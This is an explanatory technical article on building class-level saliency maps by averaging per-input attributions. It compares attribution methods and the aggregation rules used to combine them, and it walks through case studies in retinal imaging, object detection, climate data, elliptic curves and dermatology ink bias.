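# Class-level saliency maps: combining per-input attributions, comparing groups, and checking the result with experts

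## Saliency maps and the step from one input to a class

A saliency map, or attribution map, is an array of scores for how much each part of one input influences a neural network's output. A photograph's map usually has one score per pixel and looks like a heatmap laid over the picture. (Vision scientists also use "saliency map" for a map of where people tend to look.) The basic methods for computing attribution maps date from 2013 to 2017 and still make up much of what Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

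Each saliency map describes a single input. A class-level map summarises the saliency maps of many inputs from one class, such as every photograph of a lemon in a test set. Researchers use class-level maps to describe how a network recognises lemons in general, and they compare two of them to describe how it recognises lemons and limes differently. Whether these descriptions are accurate depends first on what the numbers in the individual maps mean.

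### Class scores and gradients

A classifier takes an input and returns one number per class, called the class score or logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Take a toy classifier that sorts fruit into lemons and limes from three features:

- lemon score = 2 × yellowness − 3 × greenness + 0.5 × length + 1
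- lime score = −1 × yellowness + 3 × greenness + 0.5 × length

A fruit with yellowness 2, greenness 1 and length 10 gets a lemon score of 4 − 3 + 5 + 1 = 7 and a lime score of −2 + 3 + 5 = 6. The softmax turns that one-point lead into a 73% probability of lemon.

The gradient of a score is the list of its derivatives, one per feature. Each derivative measures how fast the score changes as that feature changes slightly. For the lemon score, the gradient is (2, −3, 0.5). Multiplying each derivative by the feature's value gives (4, −3, 5). Length has the smallest derivative in magnitude but makes the largest contribution because this fruit is long.

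Both lists are correct, but they measure different things. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments, one returning 1.05 times the money put in and the other 10 times. The derivatives show that the next dollar should go into the second. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second $10,000.

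Most of these methods use the class score rather than the probability. As Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explained in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, a class's probability can rise because the other classes' scores fell. In the fruit example, cutting the lime score from 6 to 5 raises the probability of lemon from 73% to 88%, even though the lemon score stays the same.

### Five methods, and what their numbers add up to

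The toy classifier is linear, so its derivatives are the same for every fruit, but deep networks are not linear. For a small example of the trouble this causes, suppose that length stops affecting the lemon score beyond 4, so that the score becomes 3 + 2 × yellowness − 3 × greenness − 0.5 × ReLU(4 − length). A ReLU, a standard network unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The same fruit now scores 4, and a fruit with all three features at zero scores 1.

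**Gradient saliency** is the derivative of the score with respect to each input value. Simonyan and colleagues took its absolute value (for colour images, the largest across the colour channels), so a small change to a bright pixel would move the score a lot, in either direction. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map.

**Gradient × input** multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, as above. It estimates how much the feature contributed compared with a value of zero, assuming the slope stays constant between the feature's value and zero. That assumption fails for the capped length feature. The slope at 10 is zero, so the method assigns length a contribution of zero, even though length raised the score.

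**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, repairs this. The user picks a baseline input *x′* that stands for absence, often a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input *x*, then multiplies by the distance each feature has moved:

IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*))/∂*xᵢ* dα

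With a baseline of zero, the slope for length is 0.5 over the first 40% of the line and zero afterwards. The average slope is 0.2, so the score for length is 0.2 × 10 = 2.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced **layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP passes the class score back from the output layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it in proportion to their weighted inputs. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which deals with tissue slides, describes positive relevance under the signed rules as favouring the class and negative relevance as contradicting it. Ancona and colleagues note that a related method, deep Taylor decomposition, yields only positive scores. Toms, Barnes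 and Ebert-Uphoff (2019) brought deep Taylor decomposition to climate research in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*.

**Grad-CAM**, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), works on an inner layer of an image network instead of the pixels. Each channel in that layer is a small grid of responses to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the gradient of the class score, averaged over the channel's grid, then adds the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting map is coarse (14 × 14 cells for the networks in the original paper) and shows only evidence for the class.

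A saliency map satisfies completeness if its attributions add up to the output being explained, or to the change in that output from a baseline. Integrated gradients has this property because the total change in the class score along the line from the baseline to the input is the integral of its rate of change, and that rate is a sum with one term per feature. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of the attributions. A pixel with an attribution of 0.3 accounts for 0.3 points of the class score, so it makes sense to add attributions from different maps, whereas raw gradients are not measured in points of the class score.

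| Method | What one number means | Signed? | Complete? | Capped lemon score (yellowness, greenness, length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Sensitivity of the score to a small change | Not in the 2013 form | No | 2, 3, 0 |
| Gradient × input | Contribution compared with zero, if the slope held | Yes | Only for linear models and ReLU networks without constant terms | 4, −3, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the score's change from the baseline | Yes | Yes | 4, −3, 2 |
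| LRP | Share of the class score passed back to the feature | Depends on the rule | Yes, if constant terms take no share | 4, −3, 0, with 3 left on the constant |
| Grad-CAM | Positive evidence in one region | No | No | Needs a convolutional layer |

A complete attribution can still give individual features the wrong values. In the LRP row, 3 of the 4 points go to the constant in the lemon formula. A version of the rule that leaves constants out of the division distributes all 4 points among the features, but it gives yellowness 16 and greenness −12, both four times too large in magnitude.

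The baseline also affects the attributions. For a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1, Sarpong and Commey calculate that integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2 when the baseline is (0, 0). With a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature gets all the credit. They consider both answers valid because each explains a change from a different starting point. A comparison between classes therefore has to use the same method and baseline for both, or the differences it finds may come from the settings instead of the model.

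### Why one map at a time is not enough

A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over many inputs. (Ancona and colleagues use these terms differently, roughly for the difference between a derivative and a contribution.) For a linear model the two are nearly the same, because the coefficients apply to every input. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) points out that this breaks down for images, where a given pixel seldom makes a similar contribution from one picture to the next. The pixel that falls on a lemon's stalk in one photograph may fall on the tablecloth in another. That is why most methods are local.

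The obvious way to go from explaining one input to explaining a class is to look at many maps, but people take longer to view maps than computers take to produce them. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. At ten seconds per map, viewing one map for each image would take about 3,300 hours, or 83 forty-hour weeks. Each image also has 999 other maps, one for each class it was not labelled with.

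Looking at a sample is quicker and works well enough for common behaviour, but it can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a network relies on a photographer's watermark in 1% of the images in a class. A reviewer who opens 20 maps at random has an 82% chance of seeing no such case. In a large class, the reviewer would need about 300 maps for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and could easily dismiss one odd map among 300 as noise.

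A single saliency map may not show a feature that a network relies on all the time. Birchfield (2026), in the lecture notes *Introduction to Computer Vision*, trained a small network to tell cats from cars after placing a white 5 × 5 square in the corner of every car image in the training set. The square is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the world. The network learned it, with 98% accuracy on test images with the square and 63% on images without it. On the images without it, the brightest point of the gradient saliency map still fell in that corner 56% of the time, and Grad-CAM's brightest point did so 92% of the time. Someone who looked at only one of these gradient maps therefore had a 44% chance of finding the peak elsewhere. Counting peaks over the whole test set makes the shortcut much easier to notice, because for a network trained without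 the square, neither method's peak ever landed in the corner, even on images that had one.

Birchfield knew where to look, which made counting easy. A class-level map is for the more common case where nobody knows in advance where the feature is, or even what kind of feature it is.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

*What mattered for this input?* One saliency map is the right object here, with whatever faults its method has.

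Finding what matters for a class requires a rule that turns many maps into one statement, and the simplest is to average them. Another approach doesn't use individual inputs. Simonyan and colleagues generated an artificial image that maximises a class score, and Toms and colleagues applied a closely related technique to climate data. Toms and colleagues noted that the result is a single composite, so when several distinct patterns lead to the same class, it may blend them without showing which occur together. They turned to LRP partly because it handles one sample at a time, but merging the LRP maps into one brings back the same problem.

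A feature can matter a great deal for a class without distinguishing it from another class. In the original, uncapped fruit example, length makes the largest contribution to the lemon score, 5 points, but it also adds 5 points to the lime score. When the lime score is subtracted from the lemon score, the length contributions cancel, leaving 6 points for yellowness, −6 for greenness and 1 from the constant. Someone who saw only the lemon map, with length at the top, might wrongly conclude that the classifier uses length to tell lemons from limes. In real networks, we can look for what separates two classes by contrasting their scores on the same input or by subtracting the combined maps of two groups of inputs, and these methods can give different answers.

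### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what the model computes, and its plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person who knows the subject. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers repeatedly confused the two, and that human judgement can only measure plausibility. They reasoned that people who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need it.

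They made the point with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

Ancona and colleagues found a milder case in a real network that reads handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, which seems like a good reason to call it a zero. Another method, which blanks out one pixel at a time and records the change in the score, produced a more scattered map. The researchers then deleted pixels in the order that each map ranked them. The scattered map's pixels had the larger effect on the score at first, but the tidier map's pixels had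 the larger effect after about 20 deletions. The scattered map was therefore more faithful to the effects of single pixels, and the tidier map to the effect of many pixels together.

Results like that fit Jacovi and Goldberg's other proposal, that faithfulness is a matter of degree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts it for a newer kind of explanation, and requires any check to be able to refute the explanation as well as support it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggested estimating the degree separately for particular models, tasks and regions of the input space. A class is one such region, so a method could be faithful enough to use on lemons but not on limes.

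## Averaging the maps of one class

The simplest class-level map is the average of the maps of individual inputs. For gradient saliency, its value at feature *i* is

*Mᵢ* = (1/*n*) × Σ ∂*S*(*x*)/∂*xᵢ*

where *S* is the class score and the sum runs over the *n* inputs *x* in the class. This number has a concrete meaning. If we raised feature *i* by a tiny amount in every input of the class, the average class score would rise by *Mᵢ* times that amount.

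A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so its mean gradient is its weight vector. The lemon map of the toy fruit classifier is (2, −3, 0.5) whether we average over one lemon, a thousand lemons or a thousand limes. Simonyan and colleagues started from this linear case, taking the size of each weight as the importance of its pixel. For nonlinear models, they used the gradient at a particular image as the weights of a linear approximation near that image.

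In a deep network, the gradient changes from input to input, so the mean can differ from the gradient at every input. For example, the capped lemon score depends on length only up to 4. If 30% of lemons are shorter than that, the slope for length is 0.5 for those lemons and zero for the rest. The mean slope is then 0.15, which is correct for the class as a whole but not for any single lemon.

### Which inputs, and which output

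The inputs "in the class" could be those with that label or those the network assigns to it, and the two sets differ by the network's mistakes. An average map over true lemons includes the ones the network misclassifies, while one over predicted lemons leaves those out and includes any limes classified as lemons. The predicted set is useful for finding out what makes the network predict "lemon".

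Those failures can add a lot of noise. Engelmann, Storkey and Bernabeu (2021), in *Global explainability in aligned image modalities*, averaged Grad-CAM maps for a network that detects eye diseases, and found that the maps were very noisy when the network was not confident of the disease. They therefore averaged only over images that truly showed the disease, and weighted each map by the network's predicted probability of the disease. Because they divided by the number of images instead of the total weight, a disease that the network detects less confidently gets a fainter map overall. This doesn't change the map's shape, but it would affect the result of subtracting one disease's map from another's.

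The formula also uses the class score, and using the probability instead would change how much weight each input gets in the average. With two classes, the gradient of a class's probability *P* is *P*(1 − *P*) times the gradient of the difference between the two scores. That factor is 0.20 when the network is 73% confident and 0.01 when it is 99% confident. An average of probability gradients therefore gives a borderline lemon about 20 times the weight of an obvious one.

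The training loss (usually −log *P* for the correct class) behaves similarly. Its factor is −(1 − *P*), so inputs that the network classifies correctly with high confidence contribute almost nothing, and an average of loss gradients mostly reflects the inputs that are hard for the network. The sign is also reversed, because a higher loss means a lower probability. Researchers who used a network to find a theorem about knots averaged the absolute gradient of the loss. This was reasonable because they only wanted to know which features mattered.

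### Signs and sizes

Suppose a class contains four images of four pixels each, with gradient maps (4, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 4), (2, −2, 0, 0) and (−2, 2, 0, 0). The signed mean is (1, 0, 0, 1). The second pixel affected the score in two images, but its mean is zero because brightening it lowered the score in one and raised it in the other, so the gradients cancel. The mean of the absolute values is (2, 1, 0, 1), which is nonzero for the second pixel but no longer shows whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the class score.

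A simple rule can produce maps like the last two. Suppose a network uses the score *a* + *b* − 2*ab* to check whether exactly one of two pixels is on. If only the first pixel is on, the gradient is (1, −1), and if only the second is on, it is (−1, 1). The signed mean over these two inputs, which make up the class, is (0, 0), even though the network uses both pixels and nothing else.

*AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) reports this cancellation in a test on 8 × 8 images, where the label depended on an either-or rule like the one above. The paper's class-free variant averages the squared gradients over the whole training set, so they can't cancel. The brightest pixel of the resulting map fell on the relevant shape in about half of the images, compared with 5% for random maps. But the map as a whole overlapped with the shape no better than a random one did.

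Taking absolute values or squares also stops noise from cancelling. If a pixel's gradient is pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, its signed mean shrinks towards zero as we add images, while its absolute mean settles at about 0.8. An absolute map of a noisy network can therefore look bright everywhere. I'd compute both maps where possible, to find pixels that are bright in the absolute map but dark in the signed one. Such a pixel either has an effect that depends on context or is noise, and these two cases need different follow-up.

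The average also depends on the magnitude of each map's values. If we multiply the first of the four maps by ten, that one image dominates the class average.

| Rule | Original four maps | First map multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 10, 0, 0, 1 |
| Absolute mean | 2, 1, 0, 1 | 11, 1, 0, 1 |
| Mean of squares | 6, 2, 0, 4 | 402, 2, 0, 4 |
| Median | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
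| Absolute mean, after dividing each map by its largest magnitude | 0.75, 0.5, 0, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.5, 0, 0.25 |

Scaling each map before averaging gives every image equal weight. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the first map was so large. If the score really is ten times as sensitive for that image, scaling discards real information about the network. Scaling also amplifies nearly empty maps, because it stretches even tiny gradients to the same range as the others. The result also depends on the scaling rule. Dividing by the largest magnitude ranks the second pixel above the fourth, whereas dividing by the sum of magnitudes would leave them tied, as they were in the original absolute mean.

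The median resists the outlier without any scaling, but it drops the fourth pixel, which mattered a great deal in one image out of four. A watermark that affects 1% of a class would not appear in a median map.

Another advantage of the plain signed mean is that it preserves completeness. If each map adds up to the change in its own class score, the average map adds up to the average change. If we take absolute values or scale each map separately, the sums no longer match.

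### Lining up the inputs

Averaging the maps assumes that each pixel position corresponds to the same relative position on the object in every image. Engelmann and colleagues call such images "aligned". Brain scans are aligned once software has fitted them to a common template. The retinal photographs in their study only needed all the right eyes flipped horizontally. Without the flip, the average photograph has two optic discs (the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye), one on each side.

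Ordinary photographs seldom meet this assumption, and Katakam measured what happens when it fails. His images contained a four-pixel shape, and he scored each map by its overlap with the shape, which is the number of pixels in both divided by the number in either. When the shape stayed in one place and multiplied the background noise, the averaged map scored 0.337, compared with 0.060 for random maps. When the shape moved and rotated from image to image, the averaged map scored 0.080, compared with 0.061 for random maps. Integrated gradients applied to one image at a time scored 0.540, so the network had still learned the shape.

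The fixed-position result is also a good argument for averaging. Integrated gradients scored only 0.048 there, below chance, because background noise obscured the signal in each individual map. Averaging the maps recovered that signal.

After alignment, an average map can reveal unexpected patterns. In the retinal study, the glaucoma map centred on the optic disc, which the disease damages, and the retinal detachment map centred on the upper right of the retina, where detachments are more common. But the detachment map also had a bright patch in the bottom right corner of the image, outside the retina.

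Engelmann and colleagues then averaged the maps of their three diseases into one, ranked the pixels by importance, and replaced them with random noise, starting with the least important. Erasing the least important half of the image barely reduced the network's performance. They also started from pure noise and restored the least important pixels first. With only the bottom 5% restored, the network's AUC was between 0.6 and 0.7. (The AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Something outside the retina therefore carries information about the diagnosis, possibly an artefact of how the hospital took the pictures. The network did not depend on this information, since it performed well with those regions erased, but anyone planning to use it in a clinic would want to know about the problem.

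The same researchers point out that the mean map can be the same whether importance is spread evenly over a region in every image or concentrated in a different spot in each. For example, four copies of the map (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same mean as the maps (4, 0, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0, 0), (0, 0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 4). The variance at each pixel distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0 in the first and 3 in the second.

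*Towards the Visualization of Aggregated Class Activation Maps* (Cherepanov, Sessler et al., 2023) displays this second number alongside the average. Class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, weight each channel of the last convolutional layer by the network's output weights. The researchers work with data such as network traffic, where each field of a packet header has a fixed position, and group the maps by predicted class. Each feature becomes a square whose colour gives the mean, median or most common value, and whose filled area gives the variability between samples. Users can click through to a histogram to see whether a middling mean comes from many middling values or from two opposite groups. Two opposite groups are the sign that one average combines several strategies.

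### Making alignment by cropping

Object detectors make it possible to avoid the alignment problem because they draw a box around each object they find. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced *D-RISE*, a method that uses this box as a frame of reference.

The individual maps come from perturbations instead of gradients. The method covers random parts of a photograph, typically 5,000 times, and runs the detector on each masked version. It then measures how closely the best matching detection resembles the original in box position and class probabilities. The saliency map is the sum of the masks, weighted by that resemblance, so a region scores highly if the detection tends to survive when the region stays visible. The scores are never negative, so they cannot cancel each other out when the maps are averaged.

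The researchers made a class map for each category in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They cropped the saliency map around every detection in the category, keeping some of the surroundings, then normalised the crops, resized them to the category's average size and took the mean. For people, the upper body mattered most. The giraffe map showed whole animals facing left and right, superimposed. For sinks, the brightest area was above the bounding box, where the tap is. COCO's labellers had not counted the tap as part of the sink, but the detector had learned to use it.

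In the sink result, the average map suggested an explanation that the researchers had not thought of in advance. For a stricter test, they planted a shortcut by adding a coloured dot to a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in the training images, then trained a new detector. On normal images, its precision was 11% lower than the original detector's for hydrants and 13% lower for stop signs, but no lower for other categories. The average map for fire hydrants had a clear bright spot in the top left corner, where the dot had been.

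So the average map can expose a shortcut that the detector relies on only in part. But this test was easy because the dot always sat at the same point relative to the box, which is the best possible case for averaging aligned crops. If the dot had been at a random point inside each box, the bright spot would have smeared out over the whole crop, much like the moving shape in Katakam's images.

### Weather on a fixed grid

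Climate data are already aligned, since a grid cell always covers the same place on Earth. *Testing the Reliability of Interpretable Neural Networks in Geoscience* (Toms, Kashinath and colleagues, 2019) uses this alignment to study the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a pulse of cloud and rain that forms over the Indian Ocean and travels east to the Pacific over 30 to 60 days. Meteorologists divide its cycle into eight phases. The researchers trained a separate network for each week of the year to classify the phase from maps of cloud cover, wind, temperature, humidity and pressure levels across the tropics. The mid-January network classified 74% of the days in the validation set correctly, compared with about 12% for guessing.

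They then averaged the layer-wise relevance maps of all the days in each phase to produce what climate scientists would call a composite. The composites matched the known structure of the oscillation and agreed fairly well with artificial weather maps that the researchers had optimised to maximise the network's confidence in a given phase.

The networks were nearly twice as accurate as linear regression, yet their composites looked much like the standard linear description of the oscillation. Toms and colleagues concluded that the networks were more accurate because of how they handled individual events, whose relevance maps differed visibly even within a phase. If that's right, the class-level map shows behaviour that a linear model could have matched and averages away the event-specific behaviour that made the networks more accurate.

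A second set of composites tracked how relevant each variable was over the year. In general, conditions high in the atmosphere mattered most in the northern winter and those lower down in the summer, although high-level east-west winds mattered most in spring and autumn. The researchers scaled the relevance so that it added up to one in each week, so a variable's share can rise because it became more relevant or because the others became less so. Different weeks also used different networks, so some of the change between weeks could come from training.

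### Two classes, mirror images

In one example from pure mathematics, the inputs are perfectly aligned, but the result is easy to over-interpret. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. For each prime *p*, mathematicians can count the solutions in arithmetic modulo *p* and record the difference between *p* + 1 and that count. These differences, called Frobenius traces, form a sequence with one number per prime.

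*Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (Howard, Qi and Silva, 2026) describes a small convolutional network that predicts whether a curve has rank 0 or 1 from its traces at the first 1,229 primes. The data set has 17,340 curves, and the network was right on 99.88% of the 3,468 held out for testing. Each class map is the signed mean of the score gradient over the test curves that the network assigns to that rank. The network misclassified only about four test curves, so averaging by true rank would have given practically the same maps.

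After one pass through the training data, the maps were noise. By the fourth, they were smooth, and the rank 0 map was close to the rank 1 map turned upside down. By the seventh, the largest values were at the small primes. Each map is divided by its own maximum, so the values at large primes may have declined only relative to that maximum. The average traces of the two ranks also differ most at the small primes. That difference is part of a pattern called murmurations, which is visible in the average traces of many curves of the same rank but not in any single curve.

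The maps show that the network gives most weight to the region where murmurations, a known signal, are strongest. Howard and colleagues could interpret the maps this way only because mathematicians had already found the signal, so they reject the inference that the network discovered it.

The mirror image needs similar care, because two-class training produces much of it automatically. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the softmax output. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, show that the gradients of the loss with respect to the final layer's weights must therefore sum to zero across the classes. With two classes, any training step that increases a unit's weight for the rank 0 score decreases its weight for the rank 1 score by the same amount. The sum of the two weights stays at its random starting value while their difference grows. The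 elliptic-curve network was trained with the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's steps using its squared gradients, but these are equal for the two weights, so the steps still cancel. If the starting weights are small compared with what training adds, the two scores end up nearly opposite on every input, and so do their gradients.

That argument covers one input at a time, but the two class maps average over different inputs. They mirror each other only if the score difference also responds to each prime in about the same way, on average, in both groups of curves. A linear model meets this condition by definition, but a nonlinear one may not. For example, if length affected the scores only below 4, and all limes were shorter than that and all lemons longer, length would appear in the lime map but not in the lemon map.

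So two-class training alone makes a mirror image likely but doesn't guarantee it. In the elliptic-curve case, I read the mirror image as mild evidence that the network treats the traces roughly linearly, but not as evidence about number theory. The average traces of the two ranks happen to be near mirror images too, but the network's maps could mirror each other even if the averages didn't. For example, a linear classifier that separates fruit with a yellowness of 5 from fruit with a yellowness of 7 would also end up with opposite weights for the two classes.

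Two classes with opposite gradient maps can have the same map under another method. Suppose the gradients of the two classes are *w* and −*w*, and typical inputs are *x* and −*x*. Gradient × input gives *wx* for the first class and (−*w*)(−*x*) = *wx* for the second, so it highlights the same features with the same sign for both. This may be why *Graph Saliency Maps through Spectral Convolutional Networks* (2018) found the same brain regions highlighted for men and women in a network that predicts a person's sex from brain scans, though the values were consistently higher for women. The paper used class activation maps, which also measure something closer to contribution than to sensitivity.

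### How much the average would change

A class map comes from a finite sample, and a different sample would give a different map. Howard and colleagues describe the standard error of a mean as the spread of means across repeated samples of the same size. For independent inputs, we can estimate it by dividing the standard deviation of the individual values by √*n*. In the four-pixel example, the first pixel's gradients are 4, 0, 2 and −2, so its mean is 1 with a standard error of 1.3, and we can't distinguish it from zero. With 400 images and the same mean and spread, the standard error would be 0.13, and we could clearly distinguish the mean from zero.

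Because a map has many features, some are likely to look important by chance. If none of the 1,229 primes mattered on average, the mean attributions of about 60 would still be more than two standard errors from zero.

The inputs are often not independent, either. A hospital may photograph the same patient several times, and consecutive days of weather belong to the same event. A hundred days from five events are closer to five observations than to a hundred, so the simple formula would make the map look much more certain than it is. Howard and colleagues suggest computing a result on at least five independent test sets and checking how much it varies. For the sets to be independent, all of a patient's photographs, or all the days of one event, must be in the same set.

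Even a perfect estimate of this kind applies only to one trained network. Because training starts from random weights, a second run on the same data can produce an equally accurate network with a different class map, and testing the first network on more images won't reveal this difference.

In *Understanding Graph Isomorphism Network for rs-fMRI Functional Connectivity Analysis*, Kim and Ye (2020) tested how stable their class maps were. Their network used brain scans of 942 people to predict sex with 85% accuracy, based on which of 400 brain regions were active together. They split the people into ten groups, or folds, and trained ten networks, each tested on the fold left out of its training. They averaged over all ten folds to get the main maps and listed the top 20 regions for each sex. They then checked how many of those regions would also be in the top 20 of a map based on fewer people.

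| Share of the top 20 regions that persisted | One fold (about 94 people) | Five folds (about 471 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based map, women | 63.5% | 92.5% |
| Gradient-based map, men | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Class activation map, women | 46.5% | 70.0% |
| Class activation map, men | 62.0% | 92.5% |

Two random lists of 20 regions out of 400 would share one region on average, or 5%, so all of these figures are far above chance. Still, with only 94 people scanned, about 7 of the 20 regions would differ from the full sample's list. The gradient-based map was more stable than the older method's in three of the four comparisons.

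The figures for five folds probably make the maps look more stable than they are, because each smaller sample is part of the full sample it is compared with, so half of the data is the same on both sides. Comparing two separate halves would be a fairer test. On the other hand, a top 20 list has a strict cutoff, and the last three regions on the women's list have scores of 0.784, 0.781 and 0.777. A tiny change could push one of them off the list while leaving the map almost the same.

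The test also mixes two kinds of variation, since each fold has different people and a different network. The networks are fairly similar, because any two share eight-ninths of their training data. To separate the two effects, one could keep the people fixed and retrain the network from new random weights, then keep the network fixed and resample the people.

*Graph Saliency Maps through Spectral Convolutional Networks* averages saliency maps over both people and repeated training runs. It also counts how often each region ranked among the three most important, across all people and runs. When a region has a high mean but a low count, the mean is high because of a few unusual people or networks.

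## Averaging over named parts instead of pixel positions

Cropping to a bounding box lines up features that sit at a fixed point on an object, but a watermark can appear in any corner of a photograph. Suppose four photographs each have a watermark in a different corner, and every watermark pixel has an attribution of 0.08. The pixel-by-pixel average shows four faint patches of 0.02. If we instead find the watermark in each photograph, average the attributions inside it, and average the four results, we get 0.08.

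This requires a mask for each part, which is an array with a 1 at every pixel belonging to the part and a 0 everywhere else. A part with a name and a mask is a segment. The mean saliency of segment *k* in one image is

*āₖ* = Σ *Mₖ*(*p*) *A*(*p*) / Σ *Mₖ*(*p*)

where *A*(*p*) is the attribution at pixel *p*, *Mₖ*(*p*) is the mask's value there, and both sums run over all pixels. Averaging *āₖ* over the images that contain the segment gives its class-level score. The output is a list of names and scores instead of a picture.

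Dividing a segment's total attribution by its number of pixels favours small, intense segments. Suppose a skin photograph has 500 pixels of ink with a mean attribution of 0.004 and a 10,000-pixel lesion with a mean of 0.001. The ink ranks first by mean, but if the attributions are complete, it contributes 2 points to the class score and the lesion contributes 10. The mean is useful for noticing a small watermark, but the total is better for judging how much of the score a segment explains.

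### Ink on skin photographs

The method comes from dermatology. *Global Saliency* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2019) used 12,563 photographs of skin lesions in seven diagnostic classes. Doctors often mark a biopsy site with ink, and the share of lesions with ink ranged from 48% for moles to 76% for actinic keratoses (rough patches caused by sun damage), so a network could use ink as a shortcut. The researchers trained a separate segmentation network to find the inked pixels.

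They then trained the same type of classifier on three data sets:

- a baseline set with the original mix of images
- an "unbiased" set with ink in 66% of the images of every class
- an ink-only set of the 8,319 images with ink

In the second and third sets, the presence of ink is unrelated to the diagnosis. If saliency on ink reflects bias, it should vary more between diagnoses for the baseline network than for the other two. The variance between classes fell from 0.007 for the baseline network to 0.003 for the unbiased one, but with only seven classes, this is weak evidence. A test for equal variances gave P = 0.33, so a difference at least this large would appear about a third of the time even if balancing the data had no effect.

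The researchers also measured the network's accuracy as they included images with more and more saliency on ink. For melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth), accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of 0.806 on a scale from −1 to 1. For the other five classes it fell, with a correlation of −0.889. We would expect this if the network uses ink as evidence for those two diagnoses, since ink would then raise accuracy when one of them is correct and lower it otherwise. Pfau and colleagues report P < 0.0001 for both trends. But each point on their accuracy curves includes all the images from the points before it, so the points are not independent and the P-values are probably too small.

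Ink unexpectedly counts in favour of these two diagnoses. In the baseline data, 58% of melanomas and 58% of seborrhoeic keratoses had ink, compared with 66% of all images, so a network that had learned only these frequencies would treat ink as mild evidence against both. The researchers suggest that the network confuses ink with dark skin pigment, an explanation they reached by elimination and did not test directly.

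Their strongest evidence came from replacing everything except the ink with the image's average colour, which removed the lesion. The baseline network still gave the same diagnosis for 52% of the images. The unbiased network switched to "other" for 79% of them, so it kept its original diagnosis for at most 21%. "Other" is the closest of the seven classes to "don't know", and it is a much better answer when there is no lesion to diagnose.

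### Counting the brightest pixels

To keep maps with large values from dominating, Pfau and colleagues also tried a version based on ranks. It takes the most salient 2% of an image's pixels and calculates the share that fall on the ink:

*nₖ* = (number of top pixels inside segment *k*) / (number of top pixels)

Multiplying the whole map by ten leaves this share unchanged, but the share does depend on the segment's size. If ink covers 10% of an image, about 10% of the top pixels will fall on ink even when the map is unrelated to it.

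The two versions gave similar results for Grad-CAM. For a variant of gradient × input, the rank-based version no longer showed more bias in the baseline network than in the other two, and the researchers did not know why. In a preliminary comparison, though, this combination best predicted which images the baseline network would misclassify. A summary that predicts errors well may therefore still be poor at detecting bias in the training data.

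### Segment Attribution Tables

Pfau and colleagues looked at one segment that they already suspected. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, extended the method to many segments at once. They build a Segment Attribution Table for each image as follows:

1. Compute a saliency map with any method.
2. Give a segmentation model a list of names, such as "eyes" and "mane", and have it draw a mask for each one it finds. Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for twelve characteristic parts of each class and edited the list. They also widened each mask by two pixels, because saliency is often highest at a segment's edges.
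3. Calculate the mean attribution inside each mask and take its absolute value.
4. Rank the segments from highest to lowest.

Because of the order of operations in the third step, attributions with opposite signs cancel within a segment but not across images. A segment that counts for the class in half of the images and against it in the other half can therefore still get a high score.

The tables for different images then have to be merged, though they don't all contain the same segments. Relative aggregation averages each segment's score over only the images that contain it. Absolute aggregation averages over all images and counts a missing segment as zero. For ranks, absolute aggregation places a missing segment one position below the last-ranked segment in that image.

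For example, suppose 100 zebra photographs all show eyes, stripes and a mane, and five also have a watermark. Each segment has the same attribution every time it appears.

| Segment | Images | Relative mean | Absolute mean | Relative mean rank | Absolute mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 5 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 3.85 |
| Eyes | 100 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Stripes | 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
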